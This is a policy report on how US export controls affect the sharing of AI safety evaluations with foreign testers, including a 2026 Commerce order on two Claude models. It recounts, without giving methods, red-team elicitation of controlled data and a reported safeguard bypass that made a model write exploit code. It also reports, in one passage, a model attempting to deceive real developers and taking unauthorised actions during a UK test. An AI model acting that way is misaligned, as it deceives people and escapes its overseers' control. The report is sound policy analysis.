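A file that is on no control list may still need an export licence because of how the recipient will use it. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, described these "catch-all" rules in 2023. Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), exporters need a licence for any item, software or technology the regulations cover if they know it will help make or use missiles or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

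"Know" here includes being aware of a high probability, and an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out also counts as knowing. An exporter who notices a warning sign has to resolve it before going ahead. BIS can also notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular transaction needs a licence because it could involve a forbidden use.

A recipient's identity can be a warning sign. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American software company, admitted 61 export violations and faced combined penalties of about $140 million. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS said Cadence had reason to know that one of its customers was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American items. An AI company that emails a test to a Chinese university would need to know which laboratory will use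 it and who that laboratory works for.

A separate rule bars US persons from supporting the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction anywhere in the world without permission. Support includes any service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" such work. The rule applies even if nothing crosses a border and all the information involved is foreign, published or the result of fundamental research, because it controls conduct rather than information.

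For this rule, "US person" includes American companies, their foreign branches and anyone in the United States. The Canadian employee in San Francisco therefore counts as a US person when they help someone else, even though they count as a foreign person when a colleague shows them a controlled file. A related ITAR rule prohibits giving unauthorised "defence services", such as training a foreigner to develop or use a weapon.

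Bloomfield and colleagues worry that the US person rule could frighten testers. A researcher who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might seem to be assisting in the design of a weapon. They think such testing should not count as assistance, and the case for their view is strong, because the tester does not know of any weapons programme that will benefit and the work is meant to stop one. CSET also says these controls do not cover activity that takes place entirely within the United States and involves no foreigners. But Bloomfield and colleagues think the US person rule also applies inside the country, and a short statement from BIS could settle the point.

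### Why a model's own words can be controlled

An evaluator can remove sensitive material from a dataset before sharing it, but the model's answers are harder to control. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which reports work by the Law Reform Institute, argues that both sets of export rules can apply to those answers. The definitions of technology and technical data depend on what information is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it.

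Much of a model's output will be uncontrolled because models are trained mostly on public text, and the controls don't cover public information. But a model can combine scattered facts into a working plan that nobody has published, or produce information that goes beyond them. Some training data may also count as published under the EAR without meeting the ITAR's narrower test for the public domain. A reply to one user is not itself a publication, even if anyone can use the model, because only that user receives it.

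The Law Reform Institute tested whether this was a practical concern. It worked with an expert who had previously helped DDTC decide whether items fall under the ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers direct questions about several categories of the US Munitions List, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data.

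The test was a proof of concept, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The institute sensibly kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the ITAR, but outsiders therefore cannot check the expert's judgement. The article also does not state how many questions were asked or how the expert established that an answer went beyond public sources. Another specialist might have classified some answers differently. The result is good evidence that models can sometimes produce controlled information, but it does not show how often they do or how useful that information would be.

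Just Security argues that a company selling access to its model abroad counts as the exporter when a foreign user obtains controlled information, since the company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability does not require intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. The company cannot reliably check each answer, because classification can take an expert hours and depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate.

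Export control law is easier to apply to a small, vetted testing team than to millions of anonymous users, because an evaluator knows who will read a transcript and can find out each reader's nationality. If companies and officials pay attention only to the team, they will put tighter controls on the safer of the two channels.

### Reasons the controls may not apply

A company can often argue that its material is already public or is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. If it can point to a published source for every statement in an answer key, its position under the EAR is strong. Section 734.7 of the EAR contains no rule that public facts can become secret when combined, an argument the government made in the hydrogen bomb case of 1979. But experts tend to add something of their own, such as a correction to a published method. The lawyers' review of WMDP suggests that proxy questions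 avoid this problem in a quiz. They help less in an open conversation, where the model may go well beyond the question.

A more technical argument depends on the definition of "required". Many technology entries on the Commerce Control List cover only information required for a listed item, which the EAR define as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the features that bring the item under control. BIS revised the definition in 2016. Advice on keeping cells alive, which thousands of harmless experiments use, is not peculiarly responsible for any feature of Nipah virus. This argument probably places much of a general test of laboratory skill outside these entries. It is weaker for a question about one listed virus. The definition suits machines with measurable performance, and how it applies to an organism listed by name is unclear.

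Access alone may not count as an export either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the order of June 2026, cites BIS's 2016 statements that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not one. If a Canadian employee could open a folder of transcripts but never does, the company has probably not exported them. This argument no longer works once the employee reads a controlled transcript.

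The First Amendment is the most uncertain defence. Court rulings on encryption treated source code as speech but left export controls largely in place. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), a company that wanted to post files for 3D-printing guns asked a federal appeals court to suspend the State Department's rules while its case continued. The court refused, giving weight to national security, and did not decide whether the rules violated the First Amendment. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* describes the government's attempts to stop such publications as rare and controversial.

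*Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal risks to American AI regulation, lists the First Amendment as one of three likely grounds for challenging such regulation, but concludes that careful lawmakers can still regulate effectively. A company that wants to publish an evaluation would have a better free speech claim than one that wants to send it privately to a business partner. Neither could be sure of winning, and few compliance officers would approve a transfer based on a constitutional argument.

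### The package and its three recipients

The hypothetical US company from the start of the report is considering sending six kinds of file to three recipients. The table gives the likely answer for each combination under US law. The answers assume that the files are unpublished, contain nothing nuclear, and include no ITAR data unless noted. They also assume that no recipient is on a US restricted list and that the company knows of no link to a weapons programme.

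| File | British tester in London | Canadian employee in San Francisco | Chinese university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, without answers | Likely free: questions reveal little, and much biological technology needs no licence for Britain | Likely free: this counts as an export to Canada, which gets similar treatment | Uncertain: general questions are free, but detailed ones on a listed agent may not be |
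| Answer key | Likely free: the lenient rule for Australia Group members should cover it | Likely free: the same rule applies | Likely licensable: it may explain how to produce a listed agent, and China is not a member |
| Elicitation method | Likely free: it mostly describes how to use a model | Likely free: the same reason applies | Uncertain: prompting advice is probably free, but hacking tools may be controlled |
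| Transcripts | Uncertain: the model may have written ITAR data, which needs approval even for allies | Uncertain: the same risk exists, and the ITAR also count past citizenships | Likely licensable: some answers will probably contain controlled technology |
| Scores | Likely free: totals do not explain how to make anything | Likely free: the same reason applies | Likely free: the same reason applies |
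| Safeguard finding | Likely free: a description of the weakness is unlikely to need a licence for an ally | Likely free: the employee may also need it to make the repair | Uncertain: no agency has said whether a way past a model's safeguards is controlled technology |

The British and Canadian columns are almost identical, although the British tester is a foreign government body and the Canadian works for the company. The two cases differ more in what happens to the files afterwards. If UK AISI shows a controlled answer key to a colleague from Singapore, that is a deemed reexport and may need American permission. When UK AISI sends its own findings back to California, British law also applies. Azman explains in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that an AI system may need a British export licence because of what it can do, or because the exporter suspects that its outputs could support a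 weapons programme.

If an answer key contained ITAR data, the British and Canadian cells in the table would become "likely licensable". The Chinese university would have almost no chance of getting the key, because US policy is to refuse ITAR licences for China. An American expert could read the transcripts first and remove any ITAR data, but this would be slow if there were thousands of pages, and it might remove the answers that most need a second opinion.

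The scores are probably the only file that all three recipients can have. The Chinese group could learn from the scores how the American model performed, but could not use them to repeat the test on a Chinese model.

### If the company publishes the questions or signs a confidentiality agreement

If the company posts the dataset on an open website, the questions become published information under the EAR, and the company can send them to all three recipients, including the Chinese university, without a licence. The answer key remains controlled if the company withholds it, and so do any controlled answers the model gives to the published questions. The US person rule still applies, so an American could not use the public dataset to help a weapons programme.

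Publication would not cure an ITAR problem, so the company would have to check the dataset for military technical data before uploading it.

If outside academics write the questions as open research and intend to publish the dataset, it may qualify for the fundamental research exclusion even while unfinished. They could then discuss it with Canadian or Chinese colleagues. But an academic who plans to publish the questions and withhold the answer key can claim the exclusion only for the questions.

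The findings can still qualify if the academics sign a confidentiality agreement that protects only the company's own secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model. If the agreement lets the company decide whether the findings are published, the table applies, since it is for unpublished files.

Even then, the agreement doesn't make an uncontrolled file, such as a table of scores, subject to export controls. It also doesn't replace a licence where one is necessary, although a promise not to pass the files on might help persuade BIS to grant one. So an agreement that protects a sensitive answer key from leaks may also remove the company's best argument for sharing it without a licence.

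### Proposed remedies

Bloomfield and colleagues first want BIS and the State Department to publish guidance that explains which licences suit AI evaluations, promises quick decisions and confirms that honest testing does not break the US person rule. Guidance is the cheapest remedy and would help small testers most, because they cannot afford specialist lawyers. It could resolve several of the uncertain entries in the table, such as whether a method of bypassing a model's safeguards is controlled technology. But guidance only explains the rules, so an ITAR transfer that needs approval today would still need it.

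Both agencies can already license repeated transfers to named foreign parties for several years, so a company would not have to apply every time. This would suit a stable relationship, such as the one between a large AI company and UK AISI. But an ITAR authorisation covers only specified technical data, and nobody can specify in advance everything a model will write. A licence covering evaluation transcripts on named subjects might solve this if the agencies agreed to define the data that broadly. Each new foreign tester would still have to be named in the licence before seeing the files.

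The most ambitious proposal is a safe harbour that combines a licence exception under the EAR with a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organisations could then work with foreign specialists without seeking permission each time. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting it to people from low-risk countries and requiring staff screening, biosecurity rules, regular audits and records that the government can inspect. They would extend the same approach to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI made a broader, less detailed request. It mentioned vetted personnel but did not specify who would vet them, which countries would qualify or what records companies would keep.

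The exemptions for security researchers show that such a rule is possible, though they took years to negotiate and adopt. An exception for AI evaluations would have to define what counts as a genuine evaluation, or companies could apply the label to ordinary product development. If the exception covered only a list of low-risk countries, it would almost certainly exclude China, and might exclude poorer countries that have no AI company but do have biologists who could find mistakes. The nuclear part would be the hardest to exempt, since neither BIS nor DDTC can waive the Atomic Energy Act.

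Companies can adopt technology control plans without waiting for the government. Universities and defence contractors already use these plans to keep controlled information from people who aren't authorised to see it. Just Security recommends that an AI company's plan include screening staff, logging how they use internal models, securing files and rooms, training employees and auditing the results. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* explains that access matters more than job titles or visas, because a foreign employee's lawful immigration status does not remove the risk of a deemed export.

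A control plan lets foreign staff work on everything except controlled data, which it does not authorise anybody to see, and gives the company a record if something goes wrong. If the company's best virologist is from a country outside the Australia Group, the plan may keep that person away from the files they are best able to judge. Logging also creates another store of dangerous transcripts that the company has to protect.

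Guidance and multiyear licences are the best first step because they require no new exemption and would cover most testing among allies. A safe harbour would be worth the extra work if companies could show that licences still delay tests. Neither OpenAI's letter nor the Lawfare article gives an example of such a delay, but BIS could ask companies how many tests they have postponed or restricted to Americans.

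### Legal exposure as a reason to test

Export law also gives companies a reason to evaluate their models, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. If a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the company that made or supplied the model may be responsible for an unlicensed export. A careful company will want to find out whether its model does this before customers do. An exemption that removed all liability would weaken that incentive.

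The strength of the incentive depends on enforcement. BIS can impose large penalties for honest mistakes, and did so in February 2026, when Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million after its compliance staff applied the wrong legal test to exports of chipmaking equipment. But neither agency seems to have publicly penalised an AI company for what its model wrote. Companies may therefore worry more about showing a transcript to one Canadian than about releasing the model to the world, because showing the transcript looks like an ordinary export violation, while there is no precedent for penalising the release.

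Liability could also make a company reluctant to test its models thoroughly. If a test finds controlled information in a model's answers, prosecutors could later use the company's knowledge of it against the company. The catch-all rules reduce the advantage of ignorance because they treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. But a company that runs a shallow test and finds nothing is still better off than one that tests thoroughly and finds a problem it cannot quickly fix.

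Lawmakers could reward companies for fixing problems found in evaluations. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* proposes protecting developers from liability if they submit their models to testing and address the risks. The proposal concerns liability for real-world harm, but the same condition would suit export law. The government could protect the exchange of files during an evaluation, but keep the company liable if it then released the model without fixing a serious problem found in that evaluation.

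## The June 2026 licence requirement on two Claude models and its effect on foreign testers

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its newest AI models. Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass one model's safeguards. The lawyers' warnings in 2025 were about evaluation files, but this order controlled the models that evaluators test. It made no exception for allied governments. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, and no court seems to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

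### From a red-team finding to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in widely used software.

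According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch, but none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying the government had approved the release.

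Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's report reached senior officials within days of the launch.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported, placed both models under export controls for every location outside the United States and for foreign persons inside it. The controls covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, except those with US permanent residence. The company had about 90 minutes to comply and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

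Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. Just Security explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to control who could use an AI model.

### The exemption and the withdrawal

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not cover Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could vet its few users.

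Anthropic described the approved partners as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian working for one of them in San Francisco could use Mythos 5 again, but a British government tester in London apparently could not. The deemed export rule normally depends on a person's nationality, but this exemption depended on their employer.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane describes the terms in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter set no criteria for bringing it back and gave the company no right to notice, a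 hearing or an appeal.

### The dispute over severity

The government has published little of its reasoning. The fullest account, summarised by Rozenshtein, came from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

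Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence and that the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that many of the weaker models Anthropic tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one flaw.

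The comparison is strong evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report. If eight other models can write the same code, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep that code from anyone. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, because a few examples do not show a method's limits. Officials seem to have worried about this wider possibility, since CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced them that more dangerous bypasses would soon follow.

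Anthropic answers that worry by saying that Amazon's method got no further than the margin of safety in Fable 5's classifiers. The company deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them should reach only harmless material. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more ordinary programming work.

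Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Outsiders cannot repeat it without Amazon's report, which is not public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts gave some support by asking the government to lift the restrictions, but people who defend networks also wanted the models back for their own work. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the weakness justified a worldwide order, unless officials had evidence they have not disclosed.

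### A proposed scale for rating bypasses

Companies and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a bypass was, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Spencer Fane compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to rate software flaws. The June proposal scores each bypass on four criteria.

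| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The bypass greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

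The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the bypass could cause trouble. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain and breadth. The government would presumably have scored it higher on at least one of them. With the scale, the two sides would still have disagreed, but each would have known what evidence to produce.

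The proposal does not explain how to combine the four scores, or what result would justify taking a model offline. Each rating also needs a date, because capability gain falls as other models catch up and discoverability rises if the method leaks. A developer may be tempted to score bypasses of its own product low, so an independent tester such as CAISI or UK AISI would be a better judge.

A rating could be especially useful across borders because testers could tell a foreign government that a named model has a broad, easily used weakness without sending the method, which is the part of the finding that is most dangerous and most likely to need a licence. The recipient would still have to trust the rating, and a high one would be an attention hazard if it became public.

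### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets Commerce send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

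The second provision fits poorly with an order that covered every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis to fear that foreign intelligence services will use them, but it knows of no precedent for restricting every foreign person on that basis. The government could reply that a Chinese officer can open an account through almost any country, and that Anthropic could not tell users apart. That would justify strict identity checks, but it is a weaker reason to cut off a known foreign agency such as UK AISI.

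### Whether a model is controlled technology

An is-informed letter can require a licence only for something the EAR cover. Mayer Brown considers this letter the first time Commerce has treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Under the EAR, technology has to be required for making or using some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

The nearest precedent was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have put some model weights on the Commerce Control List. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run a private copy, so sending weights abroad resembles sending a blueprint. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule but did not formally rescind it until November 2026, so lawyers writing in June 2026 disagreed about whether it still existed.

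Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have applied to most of Fable's users, because they send questions to Anthropic's computers and receive answers while the weights stay there. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness.

### Whether remote use is an export

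The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export of the model. But BIS had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use other software on a remote computer is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

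Harvard Law Review compares remote use of Fable 5 with access to ordinary software. Showing source code to a foreigner inside the United States can be a deemed export. The EAR exclude object code, the version that computers run, from that rule, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. Someone who uses Fable 5 remotely sees even less of the program than someone with object code does.

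Commerce's best reply may be that foreign users could distil a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a single conversation one. Commerce could also have argued that particular answers were controlled technology, but the letter named the models, not their answers.

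The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which was still pending in June, would let BIS control remote use of items covered by the EAR. Critics of the order took the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence for that view, but it is not decisive, because legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has.

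This question matters a good deal to foreign testers because they often run their tests remotely. On the older view, a British tester who questions an American model from London receives only its answers, most of which are not export-controlled. If using the model is itself an export, Commerce can require a licence for the whole test, even if the questions are harmless.

### The lawsuit and the July hearing

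Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in a federal court in Washington. It wanted the judge to cancel the order, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product around the model. It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

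Legion also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some controls. That protection is in the statute behind US sanctions. Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no equivalent, so this was probably not Legion's strongest argument.

No decision in the case seems to have become public by early December 2026. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge with nothing to cancel. For a similar reason, the Dutch appeal court declined to decide whether Fouchier's bird flu paper had needed a licence. Legion could argue that its case still needs a decision because Commerce has reserved the right to act again. Anthropic had the most direct interest in challenging the order, but it chose to negotiate.

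Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked for the analysis behind Commerce's order and for any evidence that Anthropic's models differed from others, according to a statement from Rep. Liccardo's office. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House budget hearing in July that an is-informed letter did not require their approval and that they had not reviewed this one (S&P Global, 2026).

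Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the licence requirement "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in Commerce and pointed to CAISI. He did not describe what CAISI had found before the letter went out, so nobody outside the government can tell whether officials checked Amazon's claim against other models, as Anthropic later did.

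The hearing also changed the meaning of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary system in which developers can show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use this system. At the government's request, OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. A company can still legally refuse such a request, but HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, doubts that the system is really voluntary when an export order may follow.

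### Allied testers during the order

A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address that claim. If the peer's claim is true, an allied government knew of weaknesses in the model before Amazon's report.

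It is unclear whether Britain formally asked for an exemption. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* both reported that the prime minister's office had lobbied the White House and that a source saw "zero chance" of success, but both relied on the same Telegraph article. In the Lords, the minister said only that Britain was in touch with the US government and watching the situation.

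The European Union had even less time with the models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. At the G7 summit in France, leaders discussed with Lutnick a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to a source cited in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. An arrangement between countries would probably serve government testers better, since a list of companies might leave them out, as the 26 June exemption apparently did.

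The order did not permanently stop British testing of Claude models, and British testers had access again less than four weeks after it ended. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that UK AISI ran Mythos 5 and six other models on simulated company networks between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of 122 runs, the testers found unauthorised actions, including attempts by Mythos 5 to deceive real software developers outside the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute had published these findings and begun building stricter limits on internet access and a system to stop such actions as they happen.

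### The missing test of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. The Financial Times broke the story, which TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises.

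Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, and the evidence does not show that the June order caused it. Commerce had withdrawn the order two months earlier, and UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 since then. At about the same time as the decision, OpenAI, which faces the same export law, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic may still have wanted to avoid another dispute with the US government, but it could also have had commercial or practical reasons.

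Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, expected more exclusions because Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a worrying precedent and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, excluding the British testers could leave weaknesses unnoticed in a model that Americans also use.

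TNW suggested that the next launch would show whether the exclusion was an exception. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. The exclusion now looks more like a single decision than a lasting policy, but British access still depends on each company's choice and on Washington not objecting. The EU's cybersecurity agency had less access. In September it was only starting to test Mythos 5 and did not have the newer version.

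### The incentive to report a weakness

Customers can usually keep using a program while its maker repairs a reported flaw. In June 2026, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product while Anthropic repaired it, because a report had reached the government. Someone who finds a bypass may now hesitate to tell officials, especially if their own business depends on the model. A competitor might have an incentive to report one, since an alarming report could shut down a rival's product.

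Developers have reasons both to report weaknesses and to keep quiet. Telling the government about every weakness gives officials grounds for an order, and a company can have less to report by testing less. But a company that hides a serious weakness risks much worse treatment if somebody else reports it, and Kessler's warning was aimed at companies that do not cooperate. Anthropic responded by promising to disclose more, including notifying the government of significant bypasses, sharing its new safeguards for testing and giving officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. It also opened a public programme for researchers to submit bypasses. Anthropic made these promises just after losing its two best models for over two weeks, so they are weak evidence of what other companies will do without that pressure.

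Foreign testers could also lose access to a model by reporting a danger in it to the US government. If UK AISI told CAISI about a serious bypass it had found in an American model, and Commerce responded as it did in June, the British testers could no longer use the model to check whether the repair worked. They could avoid this by telling only the developer, but then the US government would learn of the danger later or not at all. No published case shows a tester withholding a finding from the US government for this reason, though such a case would be hard to detect.

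Commerce could reduce the risk by exempting named allied testers from any future order, as it did for trusted companies' foreign employees on 26 June. It could also publish how severe a finding must be before it acts, and give developers a fixed time to fix anything less serious. It would still need to act at once if attackers were already using a dangerous bypass. For a finding like Amazon's, a deadline of a few days would have let officials compare Fable 5 with other models before deciding whether to shut it down.

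## Sharing test results among allies and with China, 2023 to December 2026

In 2023, academics and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft proposed that even rival countries exchange evaluation data. Allied governments have since tested several models together, although the larger groups of countries have chosen less sensitive subjects. In 2026, the Commerce Department's order cut off British testers. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has announced an exchange of test results.

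### The 2023 workshop

Confidence-building measures are modest steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They became popular during the Cold War and include hotlines between leaders and exchanges of data on troop movements. OpenAI's geopolitics team and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley held a workshop on applying the idea to AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) describes the measures that participants proposed, including crisis hotlines, incident reports, joint red-teaming, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations.

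Under the last of these, AI companies would exchange sets of requests that a model should refuse, including requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear science. Companies could then measure their safeguards in the same way, and a small laboratory could run a test without hiring many experts.

The participants said that the ITAR limited red-teaming, and that many laboratories avoided the problem by testing only information that was not controlled. They named no laboratories, so the scale of the practice is unknown. If they were right, export law was already limiting tests in the areas where a model's help would be most dangerous, two years before lawyers raised the matter publicly.

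Shoker and colleagues suggested starting with facts that are public but hard to find. They thought this would be safer to try early, before models could discover new compounds that nobody had assessed. They also assumed that safety research is separate from performance research, so countries could share the first and keep the second to themselves. That assumption holds for a list of requests to refuse, but not for elicitation methods, which also improve performance.

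### What allied governments have tested together

UK AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute and now CAISI, published results from two joint tests in late 2024. They first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, cybersecurity and software development, and tried to defeat its safeguards. They then tested OpenAI's o1 in the same three subjects but did not test its safeguards. The institutes gave their findings to the developers before publishing a summary.

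The tests were only partly joint, because each institute mostly used its own exercises. The American institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it had tried. The British institute used 47 exercises, 32 of them private, and found that o1 solved 36% of the apprentice-level exercises, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. The published report gave both sets of scores but not the private exercises, which a third country would need in order to find out why o1 beat the best earlier model only in the American tests.

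Nine countries and the European Union launched a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024. China is not a member. The network's pilot exercise used software from two members, UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Members tested an openly downloadable model from Meta on academic knowledge, whether it invented facts when summarising, and its ability in several languages. A second exercise checked whether safeguards held up in ten languages. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

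None of these three exercises tested whether a model could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Members practised running the same test and comparing results without exchanging anything likely to need a licence. The more sensitive work stayed between two governments that have long shared secrets.

### Disclosure duties and the right to redact

Some laws now require AI companies to disclose their test results, while export and secrecy laws may forbid them from sending the same material abroad or releasing it at all. Suppose the hypothetical US company finds that its model gave useful advice on weaponising a pathogen. A European regulator may expect to see the evidence, but the transcript could contain ITAR technical data, and sending it to Brussels would then need the State Department's approval.

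The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows for this. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter gives the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The report must be complete, except where national security laws that apply to the company require redactions. The public may get only a summary, from which the company can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

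California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

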